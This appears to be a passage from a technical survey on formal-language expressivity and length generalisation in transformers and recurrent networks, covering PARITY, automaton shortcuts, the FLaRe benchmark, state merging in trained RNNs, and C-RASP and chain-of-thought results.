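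One wrong answer on a long string proves that the parameter setting does not compute the function, but a perfect score proves only that the network was right on the strings tested. The best LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained on a^n b^n saw strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72, so testing it on strings up to three times as long as the longest training strings would have revealed no errors.

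A test on longer inputs also does not show why a network fails. There may be no weights that let the architecture work at all lengths, as with one-layer transformers of fixed size on PARITY. Suitable weights may exist but training may have missed them, in which case accuracy is often low at the training lengths too. In a transformer, the positional encoding can cause errors by itself, because a network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols has never received the vector for position 41 and its weights have not been trained to handle it. The training strings may also fit several rules that differ only on longer strings.

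To tell these causes apart, researchers have to vary one at a time, for example by shifting the position numbers during training or by selecting networks for accuracy on longer strings.

### Composing transitions in pairs

The way a transformer computes an automaton's states affects how it behaves on longer strings. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this for semiautomata, which are automata without accepting states. The task is to output the state after every symbol of a string of length T. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T a shortcut, and look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially.

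The general construction composes transitions before applying them to a state. Each symbol corresponds to a function that maps each state to the next. For PARITY, a 0 gives the function K, which keeps the state, and a 1 gives the function F, which flips it. Composing two Ks or two Fs gives K, and composing one of each gives F. For the string 10110100, composing the eight functions in pairs reduces them to one in three rounds.

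| Round | Functions after the round |
|---|---|
| Start | F K F F K F K K |
| 1 | F K F K |
| 2 | F F |
| 3 | K |

The whole string therefore leaves the state unchanged. The automaton starts and ends in Even, which is correct because the string has four 1s. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 symbols.

Liu and colleagues' web page about the work explains that the shortcut is possible because function composition is associative, so the functions can be grouped in any way. For an automaton with |Q| states, each function is a list of |Q| next states. Attention brings two lists together at one position, and the feed-forward network composes them. Liu and colleagues used this method to prove that transformers can simulate every semiautomaton on inputs of length T with depth of order log T, vectors of length proportional to |Q| and feed-forward networks of width proportional to |Q|².

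This theorem has the per-length form, since longer inputs need more layers. A trained transformer that composed transitions in pairs would therefore have too few layers for inputs beyond some length. With one layer per round of pairing, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 symbols but not for 5,000. Because of this limit, the transformer would fail on longer inputs even if training had found exactly the weights in the proof.

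### Automata that need only a fixed number of layers

PARITY doesn't need a tree of compositions, because the result depends only on the number of F's and not on the order of the K's and F's. One layer can compute the fraction of 1s by spreading its attention evenly, and its feed-forward network can then look up whether the count is odd. This does not contradict the proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that one layer is too few, because the lookup needs a number of units proportional to the input length T. A sine-shaped activation function would remove that growth.

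In most automata the order of the symbols matters. On their web page, Liu and colleagues describe a car on a circular road with four stations. The symbol D drives the car to the next station, and U turns it around on the spot, so the car has eight states, one for each combination of station and direction. Suppose the car starts at station 0, facing forwards, and the input is DDDUDDUUD.

1. The network finds the direction at every step by counting the U's so far and checking whether the number is odd. This is PARITY, with the D's ignored.
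2. It gives each D a plus sign if the car is facing forwards at that step and a minus sign if it is facing backwards.
3. It adds up the signs, which gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and takes the remainder after division by four.

The car is back at station 0 and faces backwards because there were three U's. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the drive.

A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes generalises this method. It implies that every automaton of a type called solvable breaks down into counters that work modulo a prime number and memory units that hold a value until a new one overwrites it. Evenly spread attention implements the counters, and attention focused on the most recent overwriting implements the memory units. Liu and colleagues concluded that a depth of order |Q|² log |Q| is enough for every solvable automaton, whatever the input length.

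The width in their proof includes a term that grows like |Q| raised to a power of order 2^|Q|, which for eight states is about 10²³¹, ignoring constants. They also call the decomposition non-constructive and compare it with prime factorisation, where knowing that every number has prime factors does not give a way to find them.

Liu and colleagues found a better proof for one family of automata by studying a trained network. In these automata, called gridworlds, n states lie on a line and the two inputs move one step left or right, except that a move past either end has no effect. In a four-layer transformer trained on this task, some heads put nearly all their attention on the last time the state had been at one of the ends. From then on, the state is that end plus the sum of the later moves. The researchers used this to prove that two layers are enough for every n.

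Some automata are not solvable, such as one with five states and two symbols, where one symbol swaps two of the states and the other moves all five in a cycle. Sequences of these symbols can produce all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers of fixed depth and polynomial width, with precision of order log T bits, cannot simulate such an automaton on long inputs unless TC0 = NC1. NC1 is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose gates take a fixed number of inputs and whose depth grows like log T. It contains TC0, but whether the two classes are equal is an open question.

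Whether TC0 and NC1 differ was an open question in mid-2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls their separation widely believed but unproven, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes super-polynomial lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, some of them in complexity theory. In *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow highlights three of these results and adds that there are many more. TC0 versus NC1 is not among the three. A proof that the classes differ would make the impossibility result unconditional.

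### Training transformers on 19 automata

Liu and colleagues then tested whether training finds shortcuts. For each of 19 semiautomata, they trained 20 transformers at each depth tested, from 1 to 16 layers. They used fresh random strings of 100 symbols and gave the correct state after every symbol. Each training run used at most a few million of the more than 10³⁰ possible strings, so memorising the answers could not help.

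For every automaton, the best network at some depth correctly predicted more than 99 per cent of the states in new strings of 100 symbols. The table gives the smallest such depth for six of the automata.

| Automaton | States | Solvable | Layers | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 9 | yes | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| PARITY | 2 | yes | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Car with four stations | 8 | yes | 3 | 100% | 99.7% |
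| Even rearrangements of four objects | 12 | yes | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 60 | no | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 120 | no | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

These networks learned PARITY at their training length, whereas Chiang and Cholak's did not. The new networks used vectors with 512 entries instead of 16, and they received the running parity after every symbol, which also made the difference in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments. Training was still unreliable. Some runs improved and then got worse. With eight layers, the median accuracy on PARITY was 85 per cent, although the best run reached 99.7 per cent.

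The required depth only loosely matches the theory. The even permutations of four objects form a solvable group and those of five do not, yet the solvable case needed three more layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels for five objects may give training more information, since they distinguish 60 states instead of 12. Testing at a single length also cannot distinguish constant depth from logarithmic depth. Seven rounds of pairing are enough to combine 100 symbols, so a 13-layer network is deep enough for the full tree. Success on the non-solvable automata is therefore not evidence about the relationship between TC0 and NC1.

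Recurrent networks depended less on the labels than transformers did. An LSTM kept its accuracy on rearrangements of five objects even when only a small, random share of positions was labeled with the correct state. The transformers became less accurate as the labels became sparser, although they still solved PARITY.

### Counts and positions that training did not cover

A transformer that solves PARITY by counting must map each count to odd or even. If it has learned this mapping as a table, the table covers only the counts in the training data. Liu and colleagues tested this with networks trained on strings of 40 random bits, in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. In the test strings, they kept the length at 40 and varied the share of 1s between 5 and 95 per cent. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half, while an LSTM's stayed perfect.

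The number of 1s in the strings explains why. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, fewer than one in ten million 40-bit strings have 36 or more 1s. If each bit has a 95 per cent chance of being 1, about 95 per cent of the strings do. When Liu and colleagues sorted the test strings by their number of 1s, the transformers were least accurate on the counts that were rare in training.

The networks were less accurate on low counts than on high ones, which can't be predicted from the table of counts alone. Low counts appeared often in training because the networks had to give the parity at every position, but they appeared mostly near the start of a string. The networks had probably learned to associate the count with the position. When the researchers added a random number to all positions during training, accuracy on low counts improved considerably.

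Length generalisation combines both problems. A random string of 128 bits nearly always contains more than 40 ones, a count that cannot occur in a training string of 40 bits, and it has 88 positions that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues trained networks at length 40 and tested them at lengths from 8 to 128. The LSTM made no errors at any length, either on PARITY or on brackets nested at most four deep. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40.

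Random shifts of up to 400 positions exposed the networks to all the position numbers in the test. This greatly improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect, and removing the positional encoding had a similar effect. Unfamiliar positions therefore caused much of the failure, but not all of it. Unseen counts probably caused the rest in PARITY, as the fixed-length experiment suggests.

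On the gridworld with nine states, a positional encoding that grows in proportion to the position did as well as the usual sine and cosine waves at the training length, and much better at twice that length. A ranking of architectures by length generalisation can therefore change with the encoding, even when the encoding has little effect on test scores at the training length.

### Making the transformer step through the states

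Liu and colleagues found a remedy that makes the transformer work like a recurrent network. During training, the input alternates between symbols and states, so for the string 1011 the network reads 1, Odd, 0, Odd, 1, Even, 1 and has to predict Odd. After training, the network generates each state itself. This is a form of chain of thought called a scratchpad.

A scratchpad alone did not improve length generalisation, because the network can still count the original symbols instead of using the states it has written. The researchers therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions. With both changes, the transformers stayed accurate at all lengths up to 128 and on strings with unusual proportions of 1s. Recency bias without a scratchpad would probably not help with PARITY, because the answer depends equally on every symbol, however far back.

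This also helps explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers did not generalise to longer strings even when trained with the running parity. Labels for intermediate states help a network fit the training strings but do not make it compute each state from the one before.

With this remedy, a string of 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 passes through the network instead of the single pass a shortcut needs, so the transformer loses its main computational advantage over the LSTM.

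### Eighteen languages and two validation sets

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, an influential 2023 paper by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, compares how well different architectures handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Its tasks come from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them. Context-free languages, which need a stack, rank above regular languages, and context-sensitive languages, which need a working memory as long as the input, rank higher still. Transformers failed even on some regular tasks, including PARITY, while recurrent networks and LSTMs did well on several of them. Liu and colleagues see no contradiction with their own positive results, because Delétang's test is about length generalisation.

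Butoi and colleagues raised a different objection. The hierarchy classifies machines that answer yes or no, but Delétang and colleagues trained networks to produce an output string. Butoi and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called FLaRe, in which networks decide whether strings belong to each of 18 languages, seven of them regular. Half the strings in each dataset belong to the language. About half of the rest are random, and the others are strings from the language with a few random edits, so that a network cannot succeed just by noticing that a string looks wrong.

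The PARITY results described earlier come from this benchmark, which used the same training lengths (up to 40 symbols) and test lengths (up to 500) for every language. Butoi and colleagues used two validation sets to decide when to stop training and which version of a network to keep. The first contains strings of up to 40 symbols. It gives no information about how the rule continues on longer strings, so the results depend on the architecture's inductive bias, meaning its own tendencies. The second contains strings of up to 80 symbols and therefore favours networks that extend the rule correctly. The researchers used it to look for evidence that suitable weights exist, so they report the best of 40 runs.

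Each cell in the table gives the mean accuracy of ten runs with the short validation set, followed by the best accuracy with the long one.

| Regular language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs (first and last symbol are the same) | 99 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 83 / 100 |
| FIRST | 98 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Repeat 01 (01 any number of times) | 72 / 86 | 97 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
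| PARITY | 56 / 60 | 71 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Modular Arithmetic (sums with the right result modulo 5) | 69 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| Dyck-(2, 3) (two kinds of brackets, at most three deep) | 70 / 82 | 95 / 100 | 91 / 98 |
| Cycle Navigation (moves on a circle, then the final position) | 84 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 90 / 93 |

Transformers did best on the two languages where the answer depends on only one or two symbols. To solve these, a simple recurrent network has to carry the first symbol through up to 500 updates, and most of its runs on Even Pairs were poor. An extra objective, predicting which symbols could come next, was crucial for learning Even Pairs. The LSTM's memory cell probably makes it easier to retain the first symbol.

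A score of 100 per cent applies only to the lengths tested. Kövér and colleagues' theorem implies that even the transformer that answered every test string for FIRST correctly must lose its margin on longer strings.

Low scores are not evidence that a network lacks suitable weights. All three architectures reached only 93 per cent on Cycle Navigation, where they wrongly accepted strings with the right format and the wrong final digit. An automaton for this language needs about seven states and eight symbols, so Minsky's construction takes about 56 units. The trained recurrent networks had roughly 80 units in each of five layers, so suitable weights almost certainly exist, but 40 training attempts did not find them. The best transformer got only 82 per cent on Dyck-(2, 3), although Yao and colleagues had shown in 2021 how to construct a transformer that recognises such bracket languages.

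The mix of test strings also affects how to interpret a score. For Repeat 01, a crude rule that accepts any string that mostly alternates would accept nearly all the correct strings, reject nearly all the random ones and wrongly accept the edited ones. It would score about 75 per cent, close to the transformers' mean of 72. Butoi and colleagues found that the best transformer did worst on strings one or two edits away from a correct one.

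Some results differ between the two studies. On Even Pairs, Delétang and colleagues found that transformers struggled and recurrent networks excelled, the reverse of the means in the table. On Cycle Navigation, their recurrent networks were perfect when the task was to output the final position. Butoi and colleagues had networks check answers instead of producing them, which may explain the differences, but they also used several layers, dropout and a different activation function. Transformers failed on PARITY in both studies, so that result is more credible than any ranking from a single study.

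On the non-regular languages, no architecture was perfect except on MAJORITY, where the best LSTM got every test string right and the best transformer very nearly did. Larger networks mostly did no better.

### A recurrent network that learns PARITY for any length

In Butoi and colleagues' experiments, simple recurrent networks scored 71 per cent on PARITY on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points, so some runs found a rule that works on long strings and others did not. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) examines how such a rule develops by following a recurrent network through training. The network had one layer of 100 ReLU units and was trained on all 2,046 bit strings of one to ten symbols, using plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights. Its error also fell to practically zero on much longer strings, in tests of up to 10,000 symbols.

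They described the network at each stage of training by extracting an automaton from it.

1. They ran the network on every training string and recorded the hidden state after each one. Every distinct hidden state counts as a state of the automaton.
2. If two hidden states were closer than 1 per cent of the typical spread (the standard deviation), they treated them as the same state.
3. They fed each symbol to the network from each state and recorded which state came next.
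4. The output layer determined the answer for each state.

At the start, the small random weights put all the hidden states close together, so the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. As the error fell, it grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every string. This tree fits the training data perfectly but does not determine the outputs for longer strings, because no transition leads back to an existing state. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. The error then dropped at all test lengths at once.

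The finished automaton still had many more than the two states PARITY needs. Van Rossem and Saxe applied Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for merging states that give the same output after every possible continuation of the input, and got the two-state automaton.

### Why continuity makes states merge

The training error doesn't measure the network's answers beyond ten symbols, so the merging needs another explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute it to the continuity of the network's functions. For example, the strings 1101 and 0010 both contain an odd number of 1s, so the correct answer is the same for both whatever symbols follow. The network may answer correctly after 1101 and wrongly after 0010 while the two hidden states are close. Because the output changes continuously with the hidden state, moving the second state towards the first then also moves its answer towards the correct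 one. Reducing the error can therefore pull the two states together.

Their mathematical model treats the two hidden states as freely movable points and approximates the outputs near them by linear functions. Let d be the starting distance between the points, and let o² be the average squared difference between their outputs at the start, taken over all N continuations in the training data. The final distance D then satisfies

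D² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), with A = d² − κN·o²/d²

Here κ measures how fast training moves the hidden states relative to the output functions, and B² is proportional to the average squared difference between the correct answers for the two strings.

If the correct answers differ for some continuation, B is not zero and the points stay apart. If the correct answers agree for every continuation, B is zero, and D² is A when A is positive and 0 when A is negative. The states therefore merge if N is large enough or d is small enough. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of strings whose states merged had the same correct answers for every continuation.

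The starting weights affect d. If they are small, each update shrinks the distance between hidden states by some factor G, so two long strings start out with nearly identical hidden states. If G is ½, each additional symbol in the shorter string halves the number of continuations needed for merging. This explains why short strings often kept separate states, which left redundant states in the finished automaton.

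A related effect explains the tree in the first phase. Training moves the hidden states of long strings faster than those of short strings, because the network applies the same weights more times to a longer string. Two states that will eventually merge can therefore drift apart first. Van Rossem and Saxe found that this drift was more common in pairs of strings whose lengths differed more.

### How much training data this takes

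The model predicts a threshold that depends on both the amount of data and the scale of the starting weights, and the experiments showed one. With too few training strings or starting weights that were too large, the network fitted all its training strings but was only 50 per cent accurate, the level of chance, on strings of 100 symbols. Beyond the threshold, accuracy at that length jumped to 100 per cent. The minimum number of strings therefore depends on the scale of the starting weights. With small starting weights, the 2,046 strings of up to ten symbols were enough.

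A finite automaton that fits the training data may still be wrong on longer strings. For example, an automaton with 22 states can track the length and parity of a string up to ten symbols and reject everything longer, which produces no errors if the training strings have at most ten symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe write that training on all strings up to the number of states in the correct automaton is enough to rule this out, but it is not always enough if the learned automaton has redundant states. To guarantee that two automata with p and q states are equivalent, they must agree on all strings of up to p + q − 2 symbols. The correct automaton for PARITY has two states, so training strings of up to ten symbols are enough only for learned automata with at most ten states. Van Rossem and Saxe did, however, reduce the automaton they extracted to the two-state one, which shows that it computes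 PARITY on strings of any length, whatever its size.

The network only approximates that automaton, because the extraction treats nearby hidden states as equal. The extraction could therefore miss a small error that grows with every symbol. The tests on 10,000 symbols make such an error unlikely up to that length. If the trained weights satisfied a bound like Omlin and Giles's, that could rule out the error for all lengths.

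The threshold may explain some of the variation between Butoi and colleagues' runs. Their 10,000 training strings were sampled at random, with lengths up to 40, so two beginnings that lead to the same state seldom occurred with the same long continuation. In van Rossem and Saxe's complete set, nearly every short beginning occurs with all the same continuations, so it has far more of the shared continuations that merging depends on.

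Similar merging occurred with a tanh activation function and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. Merging cannot produce the unbounded counter that a^n b^n requires.

A transformer has no update that leads from one hidden state back to an earlier one, so merging hidden states would not by itself give it a rule for longer strings. Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo a fixed number. Its hidden states did not clearly merge, but its attention patterns first became more varied and then merged as the network began to generalise. It is still unclear how such merging could produce an algorithm in a transformer.

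## When an expressivity result does predict what is learned

How well an expressivity theorem predicts the outcome of training depends on which weights it allows, so the failures on PARITY and counting don't show that all such theorems are uninformative. Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network works only if one weight is almost exactly 1, and training from random weights did not find such a setting. A theorem limited to the kinds of weights training tends to reach would be more informative, though those weights are hard to describe in advance. Whether they include a suitable setting would be evidence of whether training will succeed.

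### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a restriction of this kind. They limited how programs in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles, may use position numbers, and called the restricted language RASP-L. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and unlikely to do so otherwise.

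Transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have RASP-L programs. They failed on PARITY, addition, and copying strings with repeats, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. To copy a string without repeats, the network can search the input for the symbol it wrote last and write the one after it. If symbols repeat, that search finds several places, and the network has to keep track of its position instead.

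Researchers have also used the conjecture to improve length generalisation. Zhou and colleagues used it to obtain the first strong length generalisation on PARITY and addition in transformers trained from scratch. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, noted that copying, PARITY and addition become solvable if a RASP-L program can run repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. The transformers they trained, which apply the same layers repeatedly, handled longer inputs better than the baselines.

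But Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that nobody had proved a link between RASP-L programs and generalisation. Nobody had completely defined RASP-L either, so it was unclear how to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

### What C-RASP programs can count

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, supplied a precise language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program computes truth values and whole numbers at every position. Information moves between positions in only one way:

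C(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i at which B(j) is true

Everything else happens at a single position. The program can combine truth values with "and", "or" and "not", and it can compare sums of counts with each other or with fixed numbers. Its answer is a truth value at the last position. MAJORITY takes three lines:

ones(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1

zeros(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0

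accept(i) = ones(i) > zeros(i)

On 1011, the counts at the last position are 3 and 1, so the program accepts.

Each count becomes an attention head that spreads its attention evenly and returns the count divided by i. The feed-forward network then compares the results. Dividing by i leaves neighbouring counts only 1/i apart, so the compiled network needs a discontinuous function, such as a step function, to answer clearly at every length. The language a^n b^n also has a program, which checks that the counts of a's and b's are equal at the end and that the number of a's with a b before them is zero.

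PARITY has no C-RASP program. The proof uses strings of only 1s, where every value in a program depends only on the position i.

1. The test "this symbol is a 1" is always true, and "this symbol is a 0" is always false.
2. If a truth value stays the same from some position on, its count either stops growing or grows by one at every step.
3. A sum of such counts eventually follows a straight line in i. A comparison between this line and a fixed number can change its outcome only finitely often.
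4. "And", "or" and "not" turn values that settle down into other values that settle down.

Each program's answer is therefore the same for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, whereas PARITY keeps alternating as the string grows. Some versions of C-RASP also let a program use the remainder of i after division by a fixed number m, or look back a fixed distance. PARITY then becomes easy on strings of 1s, but the argument still works for strings that repeat a 1 followed by m − 1 zeros, provided we compare the same position in each repetition.

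Chiang and Cholak's network avoids this obstacle by counting the 1s and then looking up whether the position with that number is even or odd. C-RASP has no operation that looks up a position by a count.

### A learner that picks the simplest transformer

Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The theorem covers transformers with a causal mask that multiply attention scores by log n and have either no positional encoding or a learned vector for each position. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner does the following.

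1. It considers all transformers that can read up to n symbols and use position only through the distances between symbols.
2. It keeps those that are right on every input of up to n/2 symbols.
3. Among these, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

The complexity adds up the number of layers, heads and bits of precision, the sizes of the weight matrices and the rank of the value matrices. It also includes a term that grows when positions attend strongly to other positions, near or far, regardless of what symbols they hold. The length of the network's vectors isn't included.

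By the theorem, this works for exactly the functions that a "limit transformer" can compute. For these functions, the complexity of the chosen transformers stays bounded as n grows, and once n is large enough, they are correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the training length. A limit transformer is a mathematical object that runs on inputs of every length. Its position vectors repeat with a fixed period, and its attention can depend on the distance between two positions only up to a fixed limit. Limit transformers can carry out every C-RASP program, so the guarantee covers every task that a C-RASP program solves. Plain C-RASP corresponds to transformers without positional encodings, and the version with remainders and fixed distances corresponds to transformers with learned position vectors.

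The proof resembles the argument for identifying an automaton with a known number of states. Bounded complexity leaves finitely many different algorithms. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs extend past the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees every short input, has an objective that directly rewards simplicity, and searches perfectly. These assumptions remove several of the obstacles that can keep training from finding suitable weights when they exist.

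### How far gradient descent behaves like this learner

Standard training has no such complexity penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep the attention term small in wide networks, so ordinary training may have a similar bias. Like Liu and colleagues, they shift the positions of each training input by a random amount.

Abbe and colleagues are more doubtful that having a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn. They consider it plausible that a small transformer could find such a program by chance. In a large transformer, however, they expect the random starting weights to mix many computations chaotically until training finds one worth focusing on.

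The experiments mostly support Huang and colleagues. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results on a set of algorithmic tasks and formal languages: transformers trained with gradient descent generalised on the tasks with a program and failed on those without one. The paper adds that all the tasks in some earlier studies lie in TC0, so membership in TC0 could not explain why the results differed between tasks.

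*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the states of the language's automaton. PARITY has two such effects, keep and flip. Flipping twice restores the state, so these effects form a mathematical group, and C-RASP cannot express any group with more than one element. It also cannot express the memory unit that holds a value until a new one overwrites it. Liu and colleagues built their shortcuts from these two kinds of parts.

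Two of the languages that Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested look almost identical. One contains the strings formed by joining copies of ab and bbaa, and the other contains those formed by joining copies of ab and aabb. The height at any point in a string is the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In the first language, whenever the height goes below zero, it must reach −2 exactly once before it returns to zero. A program can check this by counting the b's that bring the height to −1 and those that bring it to −2, because the two counts must be equal whenever the height is zero.

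In the language with aabb, each rise above zero may reach 2 at most once. Totals therefore cannot distinguish the valid string aabbaabb from the invalid string aababbab, where one rise reaches 2 twice and the next doesn't reach it at all, because both strings have the same totals. Transformers trained on strings of at most 50 symbols and tested on up to 150 performed very differently on the two languages, which earlier theories could not explain. Over a broad set of regular languages, C-RASP matched the transformers' results better than the older classifications.

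A program can also be used to estimate how many training examples are enough. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) derive such bounds from the probability that randomly sampled weights make a larger transformer equivalent to a given C-RASP program. This probability is similar to solution volume. They count only one way of embedding the program in the larger network, so the true probability may be much higher. They have not yet tested the approach in experiments.

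### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some training length is sufficient but does not specify the length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, computed such lengths for a learner that returns the smallest program consistent with all inputs up to a given length. The sufficient length is polynomial in the largest constant in the program for one-layer C-RASP programs, and exponential for a restricted kind of two-layer program.

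Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied limit transformers directly. They asked for a length N such that two networks that agree to within ε on all inputs of up to N symbols also agree to within a constant times ε on inputs of any length. For one layer with p bits of precision, they proved that it is enough to take

N = O(max(2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²))

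Here γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position vectors, |Σ| is the number of symbols and τ is the distance up to which attention depends on position. Ignoring constants, the first term is 256 with 8 bits of precision and a gap of 1, and 65,536 with the same precision and a gap of ½. Halving the permitted error quadruples the second term, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128.

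For every long input, the proof constructs a short one on which both networks behave almost as they do on the long one. In a single layer, the output depends mainly on the proportions of the symbols that receive attention, and a short string can nearly reproduce those proportions. If the networks agree on all short inputs, they must nearly agree on the long ones too.

Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compute a sine wave of the relative difference between the counts of two symbols. The test error levelled off as test inputs got longer, at a lower value for networks trained on longer inputs and at a higher value for sine waves that oscillated faster. These targets change smoothly with the counts, whereas the output of an exact yes-or-no program has to jump, so the bounds do not carry over to C-RASP.

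Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no computable length generalization bound exists for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

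1. Any such equation breaks down into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z.
2. For each small equation, a C-RASP program can accept exactly the strings whose symbol counts satisfy it. For 3 · 2 = 6, the accepted string is xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's, and the capital letters only help the program check that all blocks have the same size.
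3. A larger program joins these strings and checks that each variable has the same count throughout. It accepts some string if and only if the original equation has a solution.
4. Suppose that a computable bound gave the length by which two different programs of a given size must disagree. One could then compare the large program with a program that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length, and so decide whether the equation has a solution. Since this is impossible, there is no such bound.

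A learner faces the same difficulty. If the training data contain only rejected strings, the right program may reject everything, or it may accept a string far longer than any of them. The learner may still return the right program, but no general method can determine when the data are sufficient. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that some sufficient length exists.

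If attention also has a fixed number of bits, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential. For example, with p = 20, a small transformer can accept exactly the strings with at least 2²⁰ a's. On strings shorter than about a million symbols, it makes the same decisions as a network that always rejects.

These are worst cases over all programs of a given size, and simple targets may need far less. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and others in which models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit additions could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers.

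### Chain of thought and the TC0 limit

A single pass through a transformer stays within TC0 because each layer computes sums, products and quotients, which threshold circuits can compute in constant depth if the length of the numbers in bits is proportional to log n. This limit does not rule out PARITY, because threshold circuits can compute it by alternately adding and subtracting tests of the number of 1s, as the network with one hidden layer described earlier does.

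Chain of thought removes this limit on expressivity, since a transformer with hand-set weights can simulate any Turing machine. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that only problems in TC0 remain if the transformer writes with a fixed, finite alphabet and the idealised learner must also generalise to longer inputs and longer chains of thought. They proved that whenever a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought for a language, the language is in TC0. For any problem outside TC0, the learner must therefore fail at infinitely many training lengths, for some choice of how test length grows with training length.

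A Turing machine simulation has to copy arbitrary strings and look up what the machine last wrote at a given place, and neither operation generalises to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues changed the format of the chain of thought to avoid both operations.

They gave every cell of the tape its own marker, called a signpost token, so the network can find a cell by matching its marker. They also recorded changes of value instead of values, so the network can find a cell's current value by counting, as C-RASP requires. For example, if a cell starts at 0 and the trace records "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", there are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell now holds 1. Counting would not work if the trace listed only the written values, because the sequences 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 have the same counts but different final values.

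With both changes, the learner can generalise on the simulation of any Turing machine, and the trace length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. The signposts need an alphabet that grows with the problem size, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a real transformer has a fixed context length N, for which N/2 signposts are enough.

PARITY is in TC0, so it needs no signposts, only a suitable format. Their program alternates between E (even) and O (odd) until it has written one more letter than the input has 1s, and the last letter is the answer. For 1011, it writes E O E O. Each step depends only on the previous letter and on whether the number of letters written exceeds the number of 1s. A trace that listed the running parity after each input bit would have to read the kth bit at the kth step, and the distance to that bit changes with the input length.

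They trained transformers with 25 million weights on inputs of at most 30 or 50 symbols and tested them at up to twice that length. The tasks were PARITY, evaluating nested formulas of "and", "or" and "not", and tracking rearrangements of five objects. The last two lie outside TC0 unless TC0 = NC1. On PARITY, models trained with the new format generalised well to twice the training length, while those trained with a standard format failed. Signposts clearly improved the results on formulas. On rearrangements, signposts extended generalisation to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further.

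The researchers report results from the three best random seeds, which they selected using data that included longer inputs. The results therefore show what training can achieve with a given format, rather than what it usually achieves.

The same formats helped three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Numbering the steps in the worked examples generally improved accuracy on formulas and rearrangements, especially for longer inputs. When the models had to give the final value of a variable in code without intermediate reasoning, comments that recorded each old and new value made them much more accurate.

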